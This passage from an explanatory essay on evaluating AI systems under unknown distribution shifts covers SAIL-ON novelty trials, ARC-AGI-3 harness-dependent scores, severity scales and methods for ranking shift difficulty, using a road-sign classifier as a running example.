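By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and a fourth with military relevance.

### The course of a trial

Before a trial, the design team trains its agent on normal instances, such as ordinary games of Monopoly. The evaluators train a baseline on the same kind of data. The baseline is a good conventional system with no means of adapting to novelty.

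The trial starts with more normal instances. At a point not disclosed to the agent, the evaluators introduce a change and leave it in place until the end. They record both systems' performance throughout, and the agent has to signal when it detects a novelty. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent signals after the change and never before it. The evaluators also count false alarms and the number of instances that pass before a correct signal. They repeat the trial many times with the change at different points.

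Two ratios measure how well the agent performs after the change. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent with the baseline's normal performance:

NRP = P_agent,after / P_baseline,before

Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two systems after the change:

PTI = P_agent,after / (P_agent,after + P_baseline,after)

Suppose the baseline classifies 80% of the road signs correctly before a change and 40% after it, while the agent classifies 60% correctly after it. NRP is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the agent reaches three quarters of the baseline's accuracy before the change. PTI is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) = 0.60. A PTI of 0.5 would mean the two systems did equally well after the change.

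PTI can look good when both systems fail. If the agent had scored 0.06 and the baseline 0.04, PTI would still be 0.60, but NRP would be only 0.075. Neither ratio includes the agent's own accuracy before the change, so an agent that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 gets the same two scores as one that had 0.60 all along. Together, however, the ratios show how much the change hurt the baseline:

P_baseline,after / P_baseline,before = NRP · (1 − PTI) / PTI

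In the example, this is 0.75 × 0.40/0.60 = 0.50. A value near 1 means the change hardly affected the baseline, so an agent that does well after such a change has not shown that it can adapt.

The evaluators also calculate NRP for the first tenth of the instances after the change, and PTI for the first and last tenths, to see whether the agent recovers over time.

### Monopoly with altered rules

Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe GNOME, the simulator that SAIL-ON used for Monopoly. One of their examples shows that a novelty's effect can depend on a small detail. On the US board, Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two properties of their colour, and a player must own a whole colour group before building on it. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build at once. If both turn lime green, the game plays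 as before.

GNOME's evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties. They kept secret the software that generated these novelties, but published a second generator with examples so that design teams could practise.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report how their agent did in one of these evaluations. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple opponents, with one novelty present from some point onwards. The evaluation used three broad categories of novelty: class novelties add new kinds of object or action, attribute novelties change values such as rents, and representation novelties move properties around the board or between colour groups. The evaluators also labelled each novelty easy, medium or hard, although SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure difficulty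 in advance. Without novelty, the agent won 76.5% of its games.

| Novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 40% detected, 71.1% won | 47% detected, 64.9% won | 48% detected, 28.9% won |
| Attribute | 90% detected, 70.5% won | 90% detected, 94.4% won | 75% detected, 61.5% won |
| Representation | 52% detected, 75.0% won | 32% detected, 78.1% won | 32% detected, 81.6% won |

Detecting novelties more often did not mean winning more often. The agent correctly detected only 32% of the hard representation novelties but won more games with them than in normal play. It detected 48% of the hard class novelties but won only 28.9% of those games, when four equally good players would each win 25%. False alarms may explain some of the low detection figures, because a trial does not count as a correct detection if the agent signals a change too early, even if it also notices the real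 one.

The agent had a higher win rate than the best competing agent in eight of the nine settings. The exception was hard class novelties, where the best competitor had a win rate of 43.2%. A company that chose an agent by its average result would have chosen the weaker one for hard class novelties.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues couldn't say exactly which changes had made their agent fail, because the evaluators were still keeping the novelties secret for later tests. They knew only the category and the difficulty label. The sign company's engineers would have the same problem if an outside evaluator reported only a failure on "hard objects".

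### A smart home with new visitors

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, gives a clearer account of what changed in the smart-home tests. It describes both the evaluators' novelty generator and OTACON, a system that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise what a resident is doing. OTACON's developers learned what the novelties were only after the evaluation. They had designed the system to cope with new activities, for example, but the test included none.

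OTACON adds a probability model of normal sensor readings to an ordinary activity classifier. For each new observation x, it calculates the surprisal, −log p(x), which is large when the model assigns x a low probability. With natural logarithms, the surprisal is about 0.7 for an observation with a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. A second algorithm looks for a lasting change in surprisal and estimates when it began. If the classifier's accuracy has fallen, OTACON retrains it on data from after that point.

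Each trial covered 200 simulated days that imitated recordings from real homes, with a change between days 30 and 50. There were 90 trials for each type of novelty. The evaluators supplied correct answers only after OTACON had signalled a novelty, so a late signal delayed its retraining. The table's first four columns come from the evaluation. The values in the last column are approximate because they come from applying the formula above to the average ratios.

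| Type and change | Correctly detected | NRP | PTI | Baseline accuracy after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: extra sensors | 17% | 1.037 | 0.506 | 1.01 |
| Agents: the resident's routine shifts | 94% | 0.938 | 0.534 | 0.82 |
| Actions: data from another resident | 90% | 1.177 | 0.590 | 0.82 |
| Relations: sensors off in one room | 17% | 1.045 | 0.507 | 1.02 |
| Interactions: visitors | 91% | 0.915 | 0.602 | 0.60 |
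| Environment: cold triggers motion sensors | 57% | 1.158 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| Goals: pretended departures from home | 87% | 1.108 | 0.539 | 0.95 |
| Events: daily activities speed up | 22% | 1.058 | 0.515 | 1.00 |

Visitors reduced accuracy the most. The baseline kept about 60% of its earlier accuracy, while OTACON reached 91.5% of the baseline's earlier accuracy and usually detected the visitors within a day. OTACON also improved as it gained experience with the new conditions. After data from a second resident appeared, its NRP was 0.787 over the first 20 days but 1.177 over the whole period after the change.

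An NRP above 1 doesn't always mean that OTACON adapted well. Its developers had tuned its classifier more than the evaluators had tuned the baseline, so in most tests OTACON was slightly more accurate from the start. The data from the second resident also gave it more activities to recognise. And the baseline lost almost no performance, on average, under extra sensors, missing sensors, cold or faster activities, so those four tests were poor measures of recovery from damage.

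OTACON did at least give few false alarms, in at most 11% of trials for each type of novelty. A standard method based on detecting a rise in the classifier's error rate gave false alarms in at least 76% of trials for every type, even after tuning, because accuracy varied so much from day to day.

### Detection, characterisation and resilience

One of the main lessons Holder, Langley and colleagues draw from SAIL-ON is that an agent's performance after a novelty doesn't depend directly on detecting it accurately. In the smart-home tests, OTACON detected the missing sensors in only 17% of trials, yet its accuracy held up because the remaining sensors were enough. They call this resilience, and conclude that an agent can handle novelty through a mixture of resilience and adaptation. Similarly, a sign classifier that relies on the pictogram can still classify a sign correctly without detecting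 that its background has turned white.

In the programme's final phase, agents also had to characterise each novelty in terms of the eight types. The design teams developed ways to do this, but these descriptions did not significantly help their agents adapt. They could still be useful to people. If the classifier's output showed that warning signs had changed colour, the company's engineers would know which photographs to collect.

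A third lesson is that the company can learn only so much from Monopoly. A game-playing agent gets feedback by trying a move and observing the result, but a system that only interprets images or sensor readings has to get the correct answers from somewhere else. OTACON received them from the evaluators, but a car on an unfamiliar road usually has nobody to label the signs it passes. The sign classifier will therefore depend more on resilience than on adaptation.

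### Surprises for the designers, not the evaluators

The firewall kept the changes secret from the designers, but the evaluators had to think of every change themselves. Holder, Langley and colleagues acknowledge that true open-world tasks are those nobody has yet considered. Evaluators also have to be able to build the changes they think of. The smart-home evaluators had no real recordings of new activities, so they left such activities out, even though OTACON's developers had prepared for them. Success in such a test is therefore evidence about the changes that one group of evaluators could invent and produce, and another group might have produced different ones.

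The designers also knew the eight types of change in advance and had to teach their agents the vocabulary for them. They knew the changes would be sudden and would last until the end of a trial. The changes were therefore known unknowns to them. The test is still useful, since most engineers can also expect some change after deployment, but an agent built for sudden and lasting changes may cope badly with one that comes and goes.

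GNOME's evaluators revealed somewhat more by releasing small sets of used novelties between evaluations, so that designers could learn from their failures. They then tested on the remaining novelties. The releases also showed designers what kinds of changes these evaluators tended to invent. Kejriwal and Thomas say the method also requires some good faith. An agent might detect a novelty from an accidental clue in the software, such as an unfamiliar data format, and the evaluators relied on designers not to exploit such clues.

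Secrecy also makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results, because they can't judge whether novelties they haven't seen were trivial or impossible. Holder, Langley and colleagues accept this criticism but reply that the separation is "essential to build open-world agents", because without it the novelties would be anticipated.

The reply is convincing before a test, but less so afterwards. Holder, Eaves and colleagues published their novelty generator and the data needed to reproduce their trials. Reviewers can now examine each change and check the scores, although later design teams can't take the same test unprepared.

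### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, also relies on environments that developers haven't seen. These are abstract turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation found that people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

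According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark had 135 environments at its launch. The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the agent scores 25% on the level. A total score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the agent solved 60% of the games.

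An early test showed why the foundation keeps environments secret. Researchers connected Claude Opus 4.6 to a hand-made harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The model scored 97.1% on an environment the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. On a public test, the high score would have reflected the work of the people who wrote the harness.

Scores rose quickly during 2026, and they depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize now reports two. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve its reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. These are the main official scores:

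| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official harness at launch | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official harness at the time | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

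The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The news site EconoTimes repeated both scores on 28 October. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

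At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. A low score on an unfamiliar task may therefore partly reflect a harness that discards what the model has already worked out. OpenAI had made this complaint in July about the harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings available to all of a company's customers were fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark were not.

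Developers know the format of the secret environments because ARC Prize published 25 demonstration environments. They can build similar games for training, much as SAIL-ON's teams could practise on the public Monopoly generator. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, says these results would be consistent with training on similar games, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

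### New tasks and changed tasks

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that a system is OOD robust on a task it already performs. The agent can treat every game as unfamiliar from its first move and explore until it finds the rules. Wasted actions lower its score but harm nobody. The sign classifier gets no warning when something on the road changes, so it keeps applying rules that used to work, and its first mistake may cause an accident.

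A system can also be good at learning new tasks but bad at handling changes to a familiar one, or the reverse. An agent that learns new games quickly may keep using an old strategy after a rule changes, because nothing has prompted it to explore again. The smart-home baseline stayed accurate when a room's sensors went dead, but it never learned anything new, so it could not have played an unfamiliar game.

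SAIL-ON's ratios can't be used for a game the agent has never played, because there is no earlier performance to compare against. An evaluator could create a baseline by letting the agent master a game, then change a rule without notice and measure the agent's performance over the next few moves as well as its eventual recovery.

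## Why unknown shifts are hard to rank by difficulty

Evaluators who test a system by changing the rules of a familiar game usually want to start with easy changes and work up to hard ones. Such a series of tests is progressive if the order of difficulty is the same for different systems. Evaluators can make a series of pixel attacks progressive by raising the attack budget. Unspecified shifts are much harder to order, because evaluators need to know something about a change before they can tell how hard it is.

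### What an easy-to-hard order is for

Suppose the road-sign company tests every new version of its classifier in one very unfamiliar country, and every version gets about 5% of the signs right. The engineers may be making steady progress that is too small to change the score. If they tested in ten countries ranked by difficulty, they might see one version cope with the first three and the next version with the first five. They would also learn where the classifier starts to fail, which would help the company decide where cars can use it.

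A series also guards against tests that every system fails or every system passes. Leading scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1% in March 2026 and reached 99.9% on one harness in September. When scores are close to 0% or 100%, a benchmark gives little information about which of two systems is better.

Averaging over many tests doesn't solve this problem, because the average depends on how many of the tests are easy. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues imagine an agent that succeeds in half of 100 navigation trials. If the tester adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it passes them all, its success rate rises to about 95%, though it navigates no better than before. They recommend plotting success against difficulty and looking for the point where the curve falls. Adding easy trials doesn't move that point, but the tester needs a measure of difficulty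 to draw the curve.

A progressive series has to meet three requirements:

| Requirement | What has to be true | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Order within one kind | A stronger shift is at least as hard as a weaker one of the same kind | Fog that limits visibility to 50 metres is at least as hard as fog that limits it to 100 |
| Comparison between kinds | Testers can tell which of two different shifts is harder | Fog at 50 metres is harder than a new typeface |
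| Agreement across systems | The same order holds for different systems, including new ones | Both statements are true of every company's classifier |

Attack budgets provide order within one kind and agreement across systems, but no comparison between kinds of attack.

### Severity scales

Testers can adjust the severity of many shifts directly, for example by thickening simulated fog, adding more noise to a photograph or turning a sign further from upright. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, require only that severity numbers put the test sets in order. The values are otherwise arbitrary, so the step from severity 1 to 2 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3.

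Accuracy doesn't have to fall as severity rises. A tester who sets the noise to a high level adds that much noise to every photograph, and a classifier may still do better on the noisier set. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, by contrast, can still choose a smaller change, so a larger budget never makes the worst case easier. Rotating a digit through 360 degrees leaves it upright again, while rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it look like a 9, which puts the correct answer in doubt.

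The tester can force an order by making the rule for success stricter:

C(s) = (1/n) · #{ i : f labels photograph i correctly at every severity from 0 to s }

C(s) can't rise with s for any classifier f, because each step adds a condition the classifier must meet. But this means a mistake in light fog also counts against the classifier in heavy fog, even if it reads the sign correctly there. C(s) therefore measures how far a classifier gets on each photograph before its first mistake, which may differ from how well it does in heavy fog.

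For language-model agents, it is often unclear what a severity scale should measure. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, made 67 edits to the tools available to the model Hunyuan-3-High and grouped the edits by size. The smallest edits rewrote a tool's description, for example by falsely claiming that a file reader worked only with certain file types, and lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points. The largest edits removed a tool completely but lowered the success rate by only 5.3 points. An agent can notice a missing tool and work around it, but a false description leaves the tool working and causes no error message to alert the agent.

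This comparison uses only 19 edits of each type, and the falls amount to a net loss of four successes for the small edits and one for the larger edits. This is weak evidence that small edits are worse, but it doesn't support using the size of an edit to measure its severity.

### From mild shifts to stronger ones

Even with a sensible measure of severity, a result at one level can be a poor guide to the next. Li and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.80 in steps of 0.08. They trained models on clean digits and digits with the lightest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed for unfamiliar domains. For each method, they selected the three most accurate of 20 models at a noise level of 0.32. The table shows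 the average accuracy of these models at 0.32, 0.40 and 0.48.

| Network | Training method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network | CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | SD | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

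On the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at noise level 0.32 but more than five points behind at 0.40. On ResNet-50, ordinary training and SD were almost equal at 0.32 but about 22 points apart two steps later. The size of that gap is uncertain because each figure is based on only three models. VREx lost half its accuracy in a single step. A tester who stopped at 0.32 would have learned little about which method to choose for slightly noisier images.

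The severities were ordered correctly in these results, as every method did worse at each step. However, a method's performance at one severity did not predict its performance at the next. A series of noise levels is therefore still useful, but the tester has to run every level.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model that can handle a strong shift can handle milder ones. They trained models on clean images together with strongly shifted ones. Models that did better under strong noise generally did better under mild noise too, but this pattern did not hold for rotation. Adding steeply rotated digits to a training set of upright ones could even reduce accuracy on slightly rotated digits. A third dataset imitated photographs taken in poor light. Training on moderately dark images helped with milder cases, but training on the darkest images significantly reduced accuracy on milder cases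 and also reduced it on normal images. The order of difficulty within one kind of shift can therefore depend on a system's training. For example, a classifier trained on signs turned by 80 degrees but none turned by 40 may be more accurate at 80.

Li and colleagues mapped the parts of each image that two models relied on to see why methods that performed equally well on clean digits diverged under noise. The model with ordinary training used local details, which noise destroys quickly. The CAD model relied more on the digit's overall shape. The researchers describe a breaking point at which the local details stop predicting the label, and its position depends on the task and the shift. Testers who sample only a few severities may miss it.

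Large pretrained models can also fail under mild shifts. Li and colleagues took CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a huge collection of images and captions, and retrained only its last layer to recognise digits. On clean digits it matched networks trained from scratch. At the lightest noise level, one version of CLIP lost over 40 points more than its counterpart trained from scratch. They suspect such noise is very rare in CLIP's training images. Under rotation, which is more common, the pretrained models were slightly worse than the others at mild and moderate angles but much better at steep ones. The choice between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch therefore depends on how severe a shift is tested.

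### How researchers choose the strength of a test

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveys papers from 2024 or later on uncertainty probes, small models that read a language model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is correct. Of these papers, 54% tested only one type of distribution shift. No two used the same combination of test datasets, so one probe may seem more robust than another only because its test was easier. Stacey and colleagues call for testing under progressively stronger shifts and built a framework, ProbeDrift, to do this.

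ProbeDrift keeps the test questions fixed and moves the training data further away from them. This is a good design, because a fall in the score can't come from harder questions. Its score is the prediction-rejection ratio:

PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

To calculate each AUC, the tester discards answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and each time measures the average correctness of those that remain. AUC is the area under the resulting curve. A probe that ranks the answers perfectly scores 1, and one that ranks them at random scores about 0. The table gives the results for short answers by the model Llama-3.1-8B. The rows are ordered from the smallest shift to the largest, as judged by Stacey and colleagues.

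| Training data for the probe | Average of seven probes | SAPLMA, middle layer | HUQ-SATMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.03 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Many datasets, different task | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

HUQ-SATMD, which combines a probe with the language model's own probability for its answer, shows why testing at one point isn't enough. The probability alone needs no training data and scores 0.57 in every row. HUQ-SATMD scores slightly higher than that in the second row but below chance in the third, so a developer who tested only the second setting would have reported an improvement.

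The assumed order, however, holds only for the first three rows, where average scores fall steeply. Scores then rise slightly, although the shift is supposed to keep growing. The rise may be chance, since the main results come from a single random seed. There is also no clear reason to expect the fourth row to be harder than the third, because one has more varied training data, the other has a more relevant task, and nobody knew in advance which would matter more. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift mix several factors, including the variety of the data, the length of the answers and the change of subject, so the scale in effect compares different kinds of shift.

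### Comparing different kinds of shift

Severity 3 for fog and severity 3 for rust are not necessarily equally difficult. ImageNet-UA's original score put different attacks on one scale, but evaluators first had to train a defence against each one. In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) tried to compare the difficulty of changes to a game before any trained agent had played the altered version.

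They defined difficulty by what a change does to the set of winning action sequences. Their test game was Science Birds, a clone of Angry Birds in which the player launches birds to destroy all the pigs in a level. Fifty randomly initialised agents explored each level with and without the change for 100 episodes. Nikonova and colleagues recorded every sequence of actions that won and compared the two sets, one sequence length at a time. If N_A sequences of a given length won before the change and N_B won after it, the distance between the two sets is

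D = [ (N_A − N_B) + Σ d ] / max(N_A, N_B)

The sum adds up the distance d from each old winning sequence to the most similar new one, using only as many old sequences as the smaller set contains. The distance d is the average difference between corresponding actions and ranges from 0, for identical sequences, to 1. A final step combines the results for different lengths.

If 40 single shots win a level before a change and 10 win after it, and the matched shots differ by 0.1 on average, D is (30 + 1)/40, or about 0.78. If 10 shots win before and 40 win after, D is (−30 + 1)/40, or about −0.73, so a negative value usually means the change opened up new ways to win. Nikonova and colleagues called a change easy if D was at most 0, medium if it was above 0 and up to 0.3, and hard if it was above 0.3.

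The measure depends heavily on the number of solutions and less on where they lie. If 40 shots won before the change and 40 different ones win after it, each 0.3 from the nearest old one, D is 0.3. The change then counts as medium, even though a trained agent that keeps repeating its old shots could lose every time.

Nikonova and colleagues made predictions for 12 changes, using 100 levels for each. They then tested agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels per change. The table sorts the changes by D.

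| Change | D | Predicted difficulty | Effect on pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.16 | Easy | −5 |
| 3 | −0.15 | Easy | +20 |
| 8 | −0.10 | Easy | −13 |
| 12 | −0.03 | Easy | −7 |
| 7 | 0.22 | Medium | −19 |
| 11 | 0.23 | Medium | −2 |
| 5 | 0.26 | Medium | −7 |
| 9 | 0.28 | Medium | −17 |
| 6 | 0.29 | Medium | −9 |
| 10 | 0.43 | Hard | −10 |
| 2 | 0.46 | Hard | −13 |
| 1 | 0.76 | Hard | −35 |

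The average pass rates followed the predicted order, at 39.5% for easy changes, 38.7% for medium ones and 22.1% for hard ones, but easy and medium were less than a point apart. The individual changes fit the predictions much less well. Change 3 raised the pass rate by 20 points, while change 8, predicted easy, and change 2, predicted hard, both lowered it by 13 points. Two of the three hard changes did less damage than two of the medium ones.

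The rank correlation between D and the fall in the pass rate is about 0.57, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order and 0 no relation. With only 12 changes, this is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without changes 1 and 3, which had the most extreme effects, the correlation falls to about 0.28. The method apparently identified the change that made the game much harder and one that made it easier, but it was poor at ordering the changes in between.

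Nikonova and colleagues suggest that more random agents, more levels or better exploration would improve the predictions. That would reduce the sampling error, but random agents would still show only which actions can win, while a trained agent's difficulty also depends on which actions it will try. Their figures for the trained agents are also averages, so they can't show whether each agent found the same changes hard. Because the random agents have to play the altered game, the method is useful for an evaluator who has built 12 secret changes and wants to rank them by difficulty, but nobody can apply it to a change that is still unspecified.

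A method for photographs has a similar requirement. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, calculate a confusion score that doesn't need the correct labels. They train several networks on the same data and average the probabilities these give to each class for an image x. Writing p_j for the average probability of class j, they calculate the entropy

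s(x) = − Σ p_j log p_j

after each pass through the training data and take the mean over all passes. The entropy is 0 if every network is certain of the same class and about 0.69 if the probability is evenly split between two.

The average score was 0.36 for CIFAR-10's own test images, on which the networks were 83% accurate. For three other collections with the same ten classes, it was 0.54 for CIFAR-10.2 (69% accuracy), 0.55 for CIFAR-10.1 (71%) and 0.64 for CINIC-10 (57%). The score ranked the four collections in order of difficulty, except that it reversed the two closest, CIFAR-10.2 and CIFAR-10.1.

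The sign company could rank foreign countries in this way from unlabelled photographs. But the score measures disagreement, and networks can agree on a wrong answer. Şimşek and colleagues found that the pictures with low scores included planes over the sea, a background the networks associated with ships. If every network had learned that warning signs are yellow, they might all confidently mislabel a white one, and the score would rank white warning signs among the easy cases.

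### Do different systems find the same shifts hard?

A difficulty ranking that holds for one system may not hold for another. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with many random seeds, pixelated images were harder than ObjectNet for ResNet-50 but easier for BiT, the larger network. Both gaps were larger than the variation between seeds, so no single ranking of these two tests is correct for both networks.

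Systems agree to some extent on which inputs are hard, particularly if they have similar designs. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how hard an image is for a network by how many layers the network needs to settle on its answer. After each layer, they classified the image by the labels of the 30 training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all these classifications match the network's final answer. Clear, typical images had small depths, while confusing or mislabelled ones had large depths. Networks were also more often right when the depth was small.

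Baldock and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns anywhere in an image, with a plain network that lacks this built-in preference. The networks largely agreed on each image's prediction depth, a measure of its difficulty, but the two convolutional networks agreed more closely with each other than one of them did with the plain network. A difficulty ranking based on today's systems may therefore hold for similar systems but be less reliable for a new design. They also warn that a single number combines different reasons for difficulty. For instance, an image may look mislabelled, or it may be ambiguous even to someone who knows the label.

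There is much less sign of a common order among language-model agents. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon requires agents to use many software tools. The researchers made 12 versions of each task by changing one of four parts (the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps or the description of the tools) in one of three ways. They removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or made something false.

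Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its original score on APEX-Agents, the smallest loss of the ten models, but 28.1% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% on APEX-Agents, the largest loss, and 23.6% on Toolathlon. The harder set of alterations therefore depended on the model. Six of the ten lost a larger share on Toolathlon and four on APEX-Agents. The rank correlation between the two sets of losses is about 0.05, so a model's rank on one benchmark was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other.

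The most harmful alterations also differed between the benchmarks. Among the five models with detailed results on both, changes to the written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other alteration. A developer who ranked the 12 types of alteration on one benchmark would have had the wrong order for the other.

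These results are noisy. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, and some models solved very few of the unaltered tasks. GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 unaltered Toolathlon tasks (16%) and lost 55.6% of that score on the altered versions. If it had solved only three, with the same results on the altered versions, its loss would have been about 41%. With ten models, the observed correlation is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The study does not rule out a moderate common order, but it does not justify assuming one.

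### Estimating difficulty from other systems' results

Testers can also let the systems' results determine the order. Psychologists do this for examinations with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people who answered them at the same time. In a common version, the probability that system i passes test j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the system's ability, b_j is the difficulty of the test, and a_j describes how sharply the test separates systems just above that difficulty from those just below it. If ability equals difficulty, the system passes half the time. If ability is 2 units higher and a_j is 1, it passes 88% of the time. A statistician finds the values that best fit a table of which systems passed which tests.

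This puts fog, rust and new typefaces on one scale without any theory of why they are difficult. But the scale depends on the systems in the table. Burnell and colleagues describe psychometric scales as identified "bottom-up" from the population of subjects. Suppose all the classifiers in the table rely on yellow to recognise warning signs. White warning signs will get a very high difficulty rating, and faded yellow signs with barely visible pictograms will get a low one. A new classifier that relies on pictograms will do well on the white signs and poorly on the faded ones.

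The formula also assumes that a single number, a_j, describes a system's ability on every test, so it must rank the tests in the same order of difficulty for all systems. The statistician can check this assumption on the systems already tested, and results like those for pixelation and ObjectNet would count against it. But the statistician can't check it on systems that don't exist yet, and the method can't estimate the difficulty of a change on which no system has been tried.

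### Estimating difficulty in advance

SAIL-ON's evaluators had the strongest need to measure difficulty in advance, because they labelled their changes easy, medium or hard before the agents encountered them. The labels could be wrong. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won more Monopoly games under hard representation novelties than under easy ones. After four years, Holder and colleagues concluded that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty beforehand. They knew of no set of variables that determines difficulty, and said it depends heavily on the agent's abilities.

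This conclusion comes from experience in one programme, and it doesn't rule out something weaker than a complete ranking, such as a partial order, which ranks two shifts only when there is a reason to. Suppose the company can add fog, rust and a new typeface to its photographs, separately or together, which makes eight conditions including the unaltered photographs. The company then applies the same strict rule as for severities, so a photograph counts as a success under fog and rust together only if the classifier also gets it right under fog alone, under rust alone and with neither. Fog with rust then can't be easier than fog alone for any classifier.

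The rule orders 19 of the 28 pairs of conditions, but it doesn't compare fog with rust. With k kinds of shift, it orders 3^k − 2^k of the 2^k(2^k − 1)/2 pairs. For ten kinds, that is about 11% of the pairs, and the company would have to test 1,024 conditions. As the tester adds kinds of shift, a partial order ranks a smaller share of the pairs and requires testing more conditions. It also covers only the kinds of shift that somebody can produce.

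Another approach is to measure the environment. In *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) separate complexity from difficulty, using a framework that grew out of SAIL-ON. Complexity describes the range of possibilities in a domain, while difficulty is the challenge a particular novelty poses within it. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whether or not an agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills.

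Counting can capture some of the intrinsic part of difficulty. Doctor and colleagues compare an underwater simulator that has one type of fish, with one colour and one way of swimming, to a more complex simulator that has hundreds of types of marine life. Such counts can be informative. In research they cite on text, measures like word rarity and variety correlated strongly with a standard classifier's performance.

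Their account of a real underwater vehicle shows how much difficulty can change while the environment stays the same. The vehicle's software came from a simple simulation in which every change in the sensor readings was meaningful. Readings in the open sea were much noisier, and such a vehicle could keep revising its plans until it froze or drifted off course. Engineers solved this by simplifying the sensor data before passing it to the planning software, and the vehicle then operated successfully. This made the sea much easier for the vehicle without making the sea any less complex. Counting objects and events is therefore not enough to determine difficulty, because the extrinsic part requires knowledge of the particular agent.

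Burnell and colleagues propose scales based on the demands of a task, such as the distance to a target or the visibility on a road. Testers choose these features from theory or knowledge of the domain before looking at any results, so a new system doesn't change the scale, although it may have a different limit on it. Two cars that complete the same share of journeys can look different on such scales, since one may fail only on winding roads in fog while the other fails occasionally in any weather. A company could use the first car safely by keeping it off foggy roads.

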